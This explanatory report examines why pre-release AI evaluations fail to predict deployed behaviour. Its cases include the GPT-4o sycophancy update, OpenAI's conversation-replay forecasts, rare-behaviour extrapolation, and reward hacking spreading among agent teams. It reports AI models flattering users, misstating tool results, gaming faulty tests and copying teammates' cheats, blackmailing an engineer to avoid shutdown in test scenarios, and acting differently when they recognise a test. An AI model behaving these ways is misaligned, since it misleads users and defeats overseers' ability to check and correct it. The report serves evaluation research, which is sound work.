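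OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which scored the model's answers to prepared prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. In its safety evaluations, OpenAI mostly checked for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of ordinary users received the new version. Based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use, these users seemed to like the update.

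Expert testers also talked to the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this unease against good scores and launched the model because of the trial users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the harm, that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

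OpenAI traced the problem to a stage of training in which a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

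### Whether conditions had changed

A change in conditions is an unlikely explanation, because in the live trial OpenAI gave the new model to some users before the rest. The model was the same before and after the full release, and the users and their questions were probably similar.

A better explanation is that the trial measured the wrong outcome. It recorded whether users approved of the replies, and approval can rise with sycophancy. If users approve of 70% of balanced replies and 85% of sycophantic ones, an update that raises the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 40% would raise approval from 71.5% to 76%. This would appear as an improvement in the trial, and a larger trial would only measure it more precisely.

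The trial was also a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating.

OpenAI notes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This change is a covariate shift, and it may explain why such conversations received too little attention in the offline tests. It does not explain the result of the live trial, because users in the trial could ask the same personal questions as everyone else.

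In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. A user might enjoy flattery on the first day but be harmed by it after a month. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), an analysis of 28 cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term performance for durable capability. But OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, so slow effects cannot be the main reason it failed.

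OpenAI could test these explanations by grading the trial's conversations for sycophancy. If the rate was as high as after release, the company had measured the wrong outcome. Neither account gives this rate, but the expert testers' unease before the launch suggests that the problem was already visible.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a general "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to. Even good scores do not reliably predict behaviour with real users, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

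One study in the review resembles the GPT-4o case. Language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, but their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include OpenAI's main attempt to close the gap between test results and behaviour in use.

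### Replaying conversations with a new model

That attempt is the closest AI counterpart to forward chaining. OpenAI researchers published an early version in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, extended it into a forecasting method, which works as follows:

1. The researchers draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
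2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The researchers also search the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour before they fix the list of categories.

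The forecast origin is the date of the last recorded conversation, and it moves forward with each release. The study covered GPT-5 and three successors, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which allowed three rounds of forecasts, each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replay assumes that people will send the new model similar messages, but it does not assume that the new model will behave like the old one, because it uses the new model's own replies.

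Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with ChatGPT from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. The results therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, weeks after release. Nobody on the team looked at the observed rates until the next day, but the revised forecasts still came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

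### Predicted and observed rates

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates in cases per 100,000 replies. Each error is the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1.0. The last column gives the error of a benchmark forecast, which assumes the rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
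|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

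The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. The replay also predicted a large fall in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Instead, the rate more than tripled.

None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general. One of the closest to the harm from the GPT-4o update is emotional reliance, in which the chatbot encourages harmful dependence on itself. Its rate was forecast to fall slightly but rose to two and a half times the old rate.

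OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts across all three releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. A typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would therefore be about 15 or 7, which is close enough to tell common problems from rare ones.

The replay did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use "challenging prompts" that have made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues used both methods to predict whether nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each release. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The replay was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the challenging prompts in seven.

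The replay did not clearly beat the assumption that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4 it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how well a forecast fits the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). OpenAI stresses the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay was more accurate in eight of these. That comparison favours the replay, because it selects the categories in which assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor. The replay was more accurate in only three of the other nine categories, and before release nobody knows which group a category will fall into.

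The search for new misbehaviour succeeded once, with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The replay would have revealed it before that release. This finding was again retrospective, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

After release, the researchers could also replay GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, which allowed them to separate two sources of error. Let $F$ be the forecast from GPT-5.2 conversations, $S$ the rate from replaying GPT-5.4 conversations, and $R$ the observed rate. Then

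$$\frac{R}{F} = \frac{S}{F} \times \frac{R}{S}.$$

The first factor reflects how conversations changed from one model to the other. The second reflects flaws in the simulation, because $S$ and $R$ involve the same model and the same kind of conversations.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was 21, so flaws in the simulation must have multiplied it by at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main flaw was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

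This is encouraging for the method, but it also means that the study tested the replay across only a moderate change in conversations between the two models. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the replay would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Conditions also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, the weekly rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did between successive models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, as in a sliding window. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before their measurements of GPT-5.4 began.

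Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used much older data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered between April 2023 and May 2024, and compared the results with misbehaviour in current use. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools) as in the other categories. WildChat's users had volunteered to share their conversations, so the age of the data may not explain the whole difference.

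### Tests that a model recognises

A model is also less likely to detect a test that uses real conversations than one that uses invented prompts. If a model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, it may behave differently from how it behaves in use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might check or grade its work.

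| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning with metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |

The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It does not show that the model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or that doing so changes its behaviour. The second column bears more directly on this, but it relies on the model's written reasoning being a fair record of how it reached its answer.

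The effect on a test can be large if behaviour does change. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate $a$ when it treats a conversation as a test and at rate $b$ otherwise. If it treats a share $q$ of conversations as tests, its overall rate is

$$r = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 1%, $b$ is 5%, and the model classifies 99% of test prompts but only 5% of real conversations as tests. The rate is then 1.04% in the test and 4.8% in use. The model is the same in both cases and only the inputs differ, so this is a covariate shift that the test itself creates. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would not reveal it.

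Experiments suggest that such differences are real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced current models' test results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes an experiment in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

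Models can also behave worse in tests than in use. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases in which Google's Gemini models took unethical actions even though their reasoning clearly treated the scenario as simulated or fictional. A model might treat harm in a fictional setting as unimportant. Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

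### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Replay can detect misbehaviour only if it is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the method's current limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, but some users of a chatbot with millions of users would eventually encounter it.

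Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe reply many times and a harmful one occasionally. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. With $n$ queries whose elicitation probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

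$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If every query has a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 0.1% for 1,000 queries and 63% for a million. In practice some queries are far more likely than others to produce one, so most of the risk may come from the worst few. The forecaster needs to know how likely the worst query is to produce a harmful response in a set much larger than the test.

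Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory about extreme values suggests that for large $n$,

$$\log(1/n) = a\psi_n + b,$$

which is a straight line. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

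For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. One query in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of at least 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 a probability of at least 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries could easily produce no harmful reply, and its results could still be used to predict these higher probabilities.

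To check the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and generated 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in samples of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and the four models they tested, the figure was 72%.

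A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some misses were much larger. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake before a release, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on extreme scores.

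Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, because calculating it takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average logarithmic error of only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, but covered at most 10,000 queries.

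The method assumes that queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same AI system wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues state that they studied changes in the number of queries, but not changes in the kind of query.

This assumption matters because the fitted line may not hold for new kinds of query, and people who want harmful replies have good reason to look for new tricks. Suppose that after release one query in 10,000 uses a new trick that produces a harmful reply 10% of the time. A million queries would then include about 100 uses of the trick and about ten harmful replies from it, whatever the forecast based on the old queries.

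### What recorded conversations can represent

Testers can use recorded conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave if people ask for familiar things more or less often than before. Suppose the model misbehaves in 200 of every 100,000 replies about personal problems and in 20 of every 100,000 others. If personal conversations make up 2% of the total, the overall rate is 23.6 per 100,000. If their share grows to 10%, the rate becomes 38. A tester can calculate this by giving the personal conversations more weight, though someone has to predict their new share.

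New groups of users are harder to represent. Weighting helps only if the records contain enough people with similar needs and ways of asking. OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, so it could not show how a model would behave when a company adopts ChatGPT for its staff. It also included only conversations between one user and one chatbot, with no groups of agents working together.

The records contain no responses from new tools. Familiar tools are also a problem, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the tools in about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool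 responses and read-only access to some services.

A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. This is a strong result for tools with existing records. The original session is less useful when a new model takes a very different route, and a new tool has no past responses to copy.

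New capabilities change what people ask a chatbot to do. Users who know that it fails at a task stop giving it that task, so the old records contain few examples of it. When a better model arrives, they may give it longer and riskier work. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents, then built tests from the failures it had observed, which it could not have done before the model was in use. It now advises that tests match real use in the mix and length of tasks.

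Recorded conversations also cannot show how people respond to the new model, because the replay stops after one reply and the recorded user was answering a different model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns. But a sycophantic reply may lead a user to share a more extreme idea, which the model then praises too. This escalation matters most for harms like those of the GPT-4o update.

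OpenAI also looks for misbehaviour by searching past conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened. This method requires the user's next message, which the replay does not include. It could also miss sycophancy, because a flattered user may seem happy.

A small early release would record real responses to the new model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Grading their conversations for sycophancy and other specific problems, instead of counting approval, would avoid the main weakness of the April trial. But Jones and colleagues note that data from an early release do not cover later changes. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled.

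## Two experiments in which AI test results stopped predicting behaviour

OpenAI's replay covered conversations between one user and one chatbot, so it could not show how a model behaves among other AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that a model that seldom cheated alone nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained models on scenarios like those in a test of misconduct. The models then did much better on that test but no better on separate audits.

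### Cheating among teammates

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. In Vaid's experiments, each agent received a programming problem and a file of visible tests. One test contained a wrong answer, such as 13 when the right output was 12, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code that treated test inputs as special cases, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent might add a line that returned 13 for that one input.

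Vaid ran 17 experiments and registered each one's design, sample size and main comparisons in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results describe that model.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

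Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect of the record, because the teams had produced their own records. Agents cheat more on some problems than on others, and a team with a cheat in its record was more likely to be working on one of those problems. Later experiments avoided this by using prepared records and changing one feature at a time. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

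The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Agents could therefore start cheating without a teammate's example once they knew how the system accepted work.

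Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, which supplied a third of the network data, every agent except the planted cheater followed the rule.

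### Differences between models, and remedies

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. But if the trials were independent, a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of them. In a team of 16 such models, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would cheat.

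One also cannot assume that Anthropic's models generally resist copying. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied cheats that manipulate the testing software. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied these cheats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. The two studies used different models and different cheats, so either difference could explain the reversal.

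Vaid tried several ways to stop the spread. The table shows the share of agents that cheated. The results are for GPT-5.6 Luna unless another model is listed.

| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings in the networks, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
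| Note that the visible test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| Note that the record was for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |

After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabelled. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the faulty test. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

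### A predictor that never varies

An evaluator who tests every agent alone cannot learn how a teammate's conduct affects it, because no agent in the test has a teammate. Let $z$ be 1 if an agent sees one accepted cheat and 0 if it sees none. The results for GPT-4.1 can then be written as

$$P(\text{cheat}) = 0.09 + 0.77z.$$

$z$ is always 0 in the evaluator's data, so the term $0.77z$ disappears. A regression estimates the slope by dividing the covariance of $z$ and cheating by the variance of $z$, which here gives 0/0. Slopes of 0, 0.77 and −0.05 fit the data equally well. Testing more agents would make the estimate of the 9% more precise but would not help estimate the slope.

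A feature importance score would make this gap look like a finding. If a share $q$ of agents see an accepted cheat, the mean absolute Shapley value of $z$ in this linear model is $2q(1-q) \times 0.77$.

| Share of agents that see an accepted cheat | Share that cheat | Importance of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 86% | 0 |

The importance of a teammate's conduct is zero in the first row because that input never varies, although it affects an agent as much there as in every other row. An evaluator with data only from that row should describe the importance as unmeasured. The importance is also zero in the last row, where most agents cheat.

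The building features in Hong Kong were different because they varied in both periods. The number of floors earned no points in the early waves, but the towers already differed in height, so the network could measure, though noisily, whether height helped to predict cases. The Omicron variant is a closer parallel to the missing teammate. It did not exist during waves 1–4, so comparing buildings in those waves could not have shown how it would spread.

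The change from working alone to working in a team is a covariate shift. The model's weights and its response to any given record stay the same, but agents encounter records that never appeared in the test. An evaluator who recorded only the programming problem and the model's name might call it a concept shift, as with the employment model that left out education.

### What an evaluator could have tested

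An evaluator who knew that a customer planned to use agents in teams could have tested them in teams. Seven months before Vaid's study, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared the same models alone and in teams on 12 business tasks. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely, scoring 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point scale. Some of this gap came from single agents refusing the work, but it was still 2.27 points without refusals.

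In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents, and teams of one manager and eight programmers, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, balancing missed cases against cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was about one point lower. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agent and team of the five models. An operator therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of single agents, or from a small gap on a different task.

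Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often kept to their own part of the work and left system-wide safety problems to others. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, in the configuration planned for use, over multiple rounds of interaction. Such a test would have included the sentence about acceptance in Vaid's team instructions, even if nobody suspected that it mattered. But results from one configuration may not hold for another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents acted could change a small model's approval rate by up to 59 percentage points.

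A test that copies the planned system can also miss a rare first cheat. If one team in 1,000 produces a cheat unaided, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 tested teams will produce one, and the test will then show nothing about how cheating spreads. The evaluator has to plant a cheat, as Vaid did in most of the experiments. Those experiments measure how far a cheat spreads once it exists, but provide little evidence of how often one will appear in real work.

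An agent can start cheating without an experimenter's help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that in a Google DeepMind experiment, one agent found a way to fool a proof checker, and other agents picked up the fraudulent proofs from a shared library. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad conduct spreading between agents outside planned experiments, but says it is unclear how strong the effect is. Agents that found the others' messages may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's comparison of 94% with 4% has the same problem.

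Vaid's results suggest testing the same model on the same task with an empty record, an honest one, an accepted cheat and a rejected cheat. The evaluator should also vary conditions together, because changing one at a time could hide that warnings fail after a cheat has been accepted. Ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 combinations. Knowing the planned use helps the evaluator decide which to test first, but people think of some problems only after they occur. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test, inspired by behaviour in real use, in which three agents received conflicting orders for the same software and sabotaged one another.

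### Training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of trials in one such scenario.

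The team further trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misconduct in the three scenarios.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
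| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training did equally well on this test. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour, although its training set was one twenty-eighth the size.

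In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI explains what would be right and why. Anthropic generated them with Claude, which then rewrote each reply to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate in the test was 19%. The quality of the explanations therefore mattered as well as the topic.

Documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment, though the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns later. Two models first trained on different documents adopted different values, even though their later training was identical.

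### How training weakens an indicator

If earlier models misbehaved half as often in other situations as in the test, a test rate of 22% would correctly forecast a rate of 11% elsewhere. If training on similar scenarios then cut the test rate to 1% and changed nothing else, the same rule would give a forecast of 0.5%, but the true rate elsewhere would still be 11%. This would be a concept shift, a change in the relation between the score and other behaviour, caused by the developer's own training.

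Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model reached a blackmail rate near zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Models can also score well because they recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility about Sonnet 4.5, which had a misconduct rate of 0% in Anthropic's pre-release tests.

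*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains with a simple calculation why a test is more informative if developers keep it out of training. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. If the developer tries methods at random and tests each model only after training, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

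$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

If the developer instead trains models to pass, and a misaligned model can easily learn to do so, nearly every model passes. A pass is then almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a model that passes is aligned stays near 10%.

The 50% depends on the assumed numbers. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. The methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less. A test also loses some of its value when developers use its scores to decide what to try next, even if they never train on it. Kutasov and colleagues used the dilemma test to compare many sets of training examples, so selection partly explains the advice set's 1% on that test, and its better score on the wider audits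 is stronger evidence.

Those audits are still tests, and the study did not measure how the models behave in ordinary use. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say that the methods may work less well on more capable ones. Anthropic has used the methods on every model since Opus 4.5, and reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail in it. The test has become another predictor that doesn't vary, so it can no longer show which new models are safer.

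Knowing the planned use would have helped an evaluator find the original failure. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, although customers would also use the models as agents. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap largely caused the blackmail. An evaluator who knew about the planned use could have tested the models as agents, and Anthropic's assessment did find the problem during training. But knowing the planned use would not have shown that a later score of zero no longer predicted behaviour, because that required a measure that training had not affected.

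*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum essay, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. Developers have to choose which to hold back before training starts, and those tests should cover different kinds of situation from the ones used in training. If a developer generated 10,000 blackmail scenarios and held back a random tenth, those would closely resemble the scenarios used in training, and a good score on them would be little evidence that the model would avoid sabotage or fraud.
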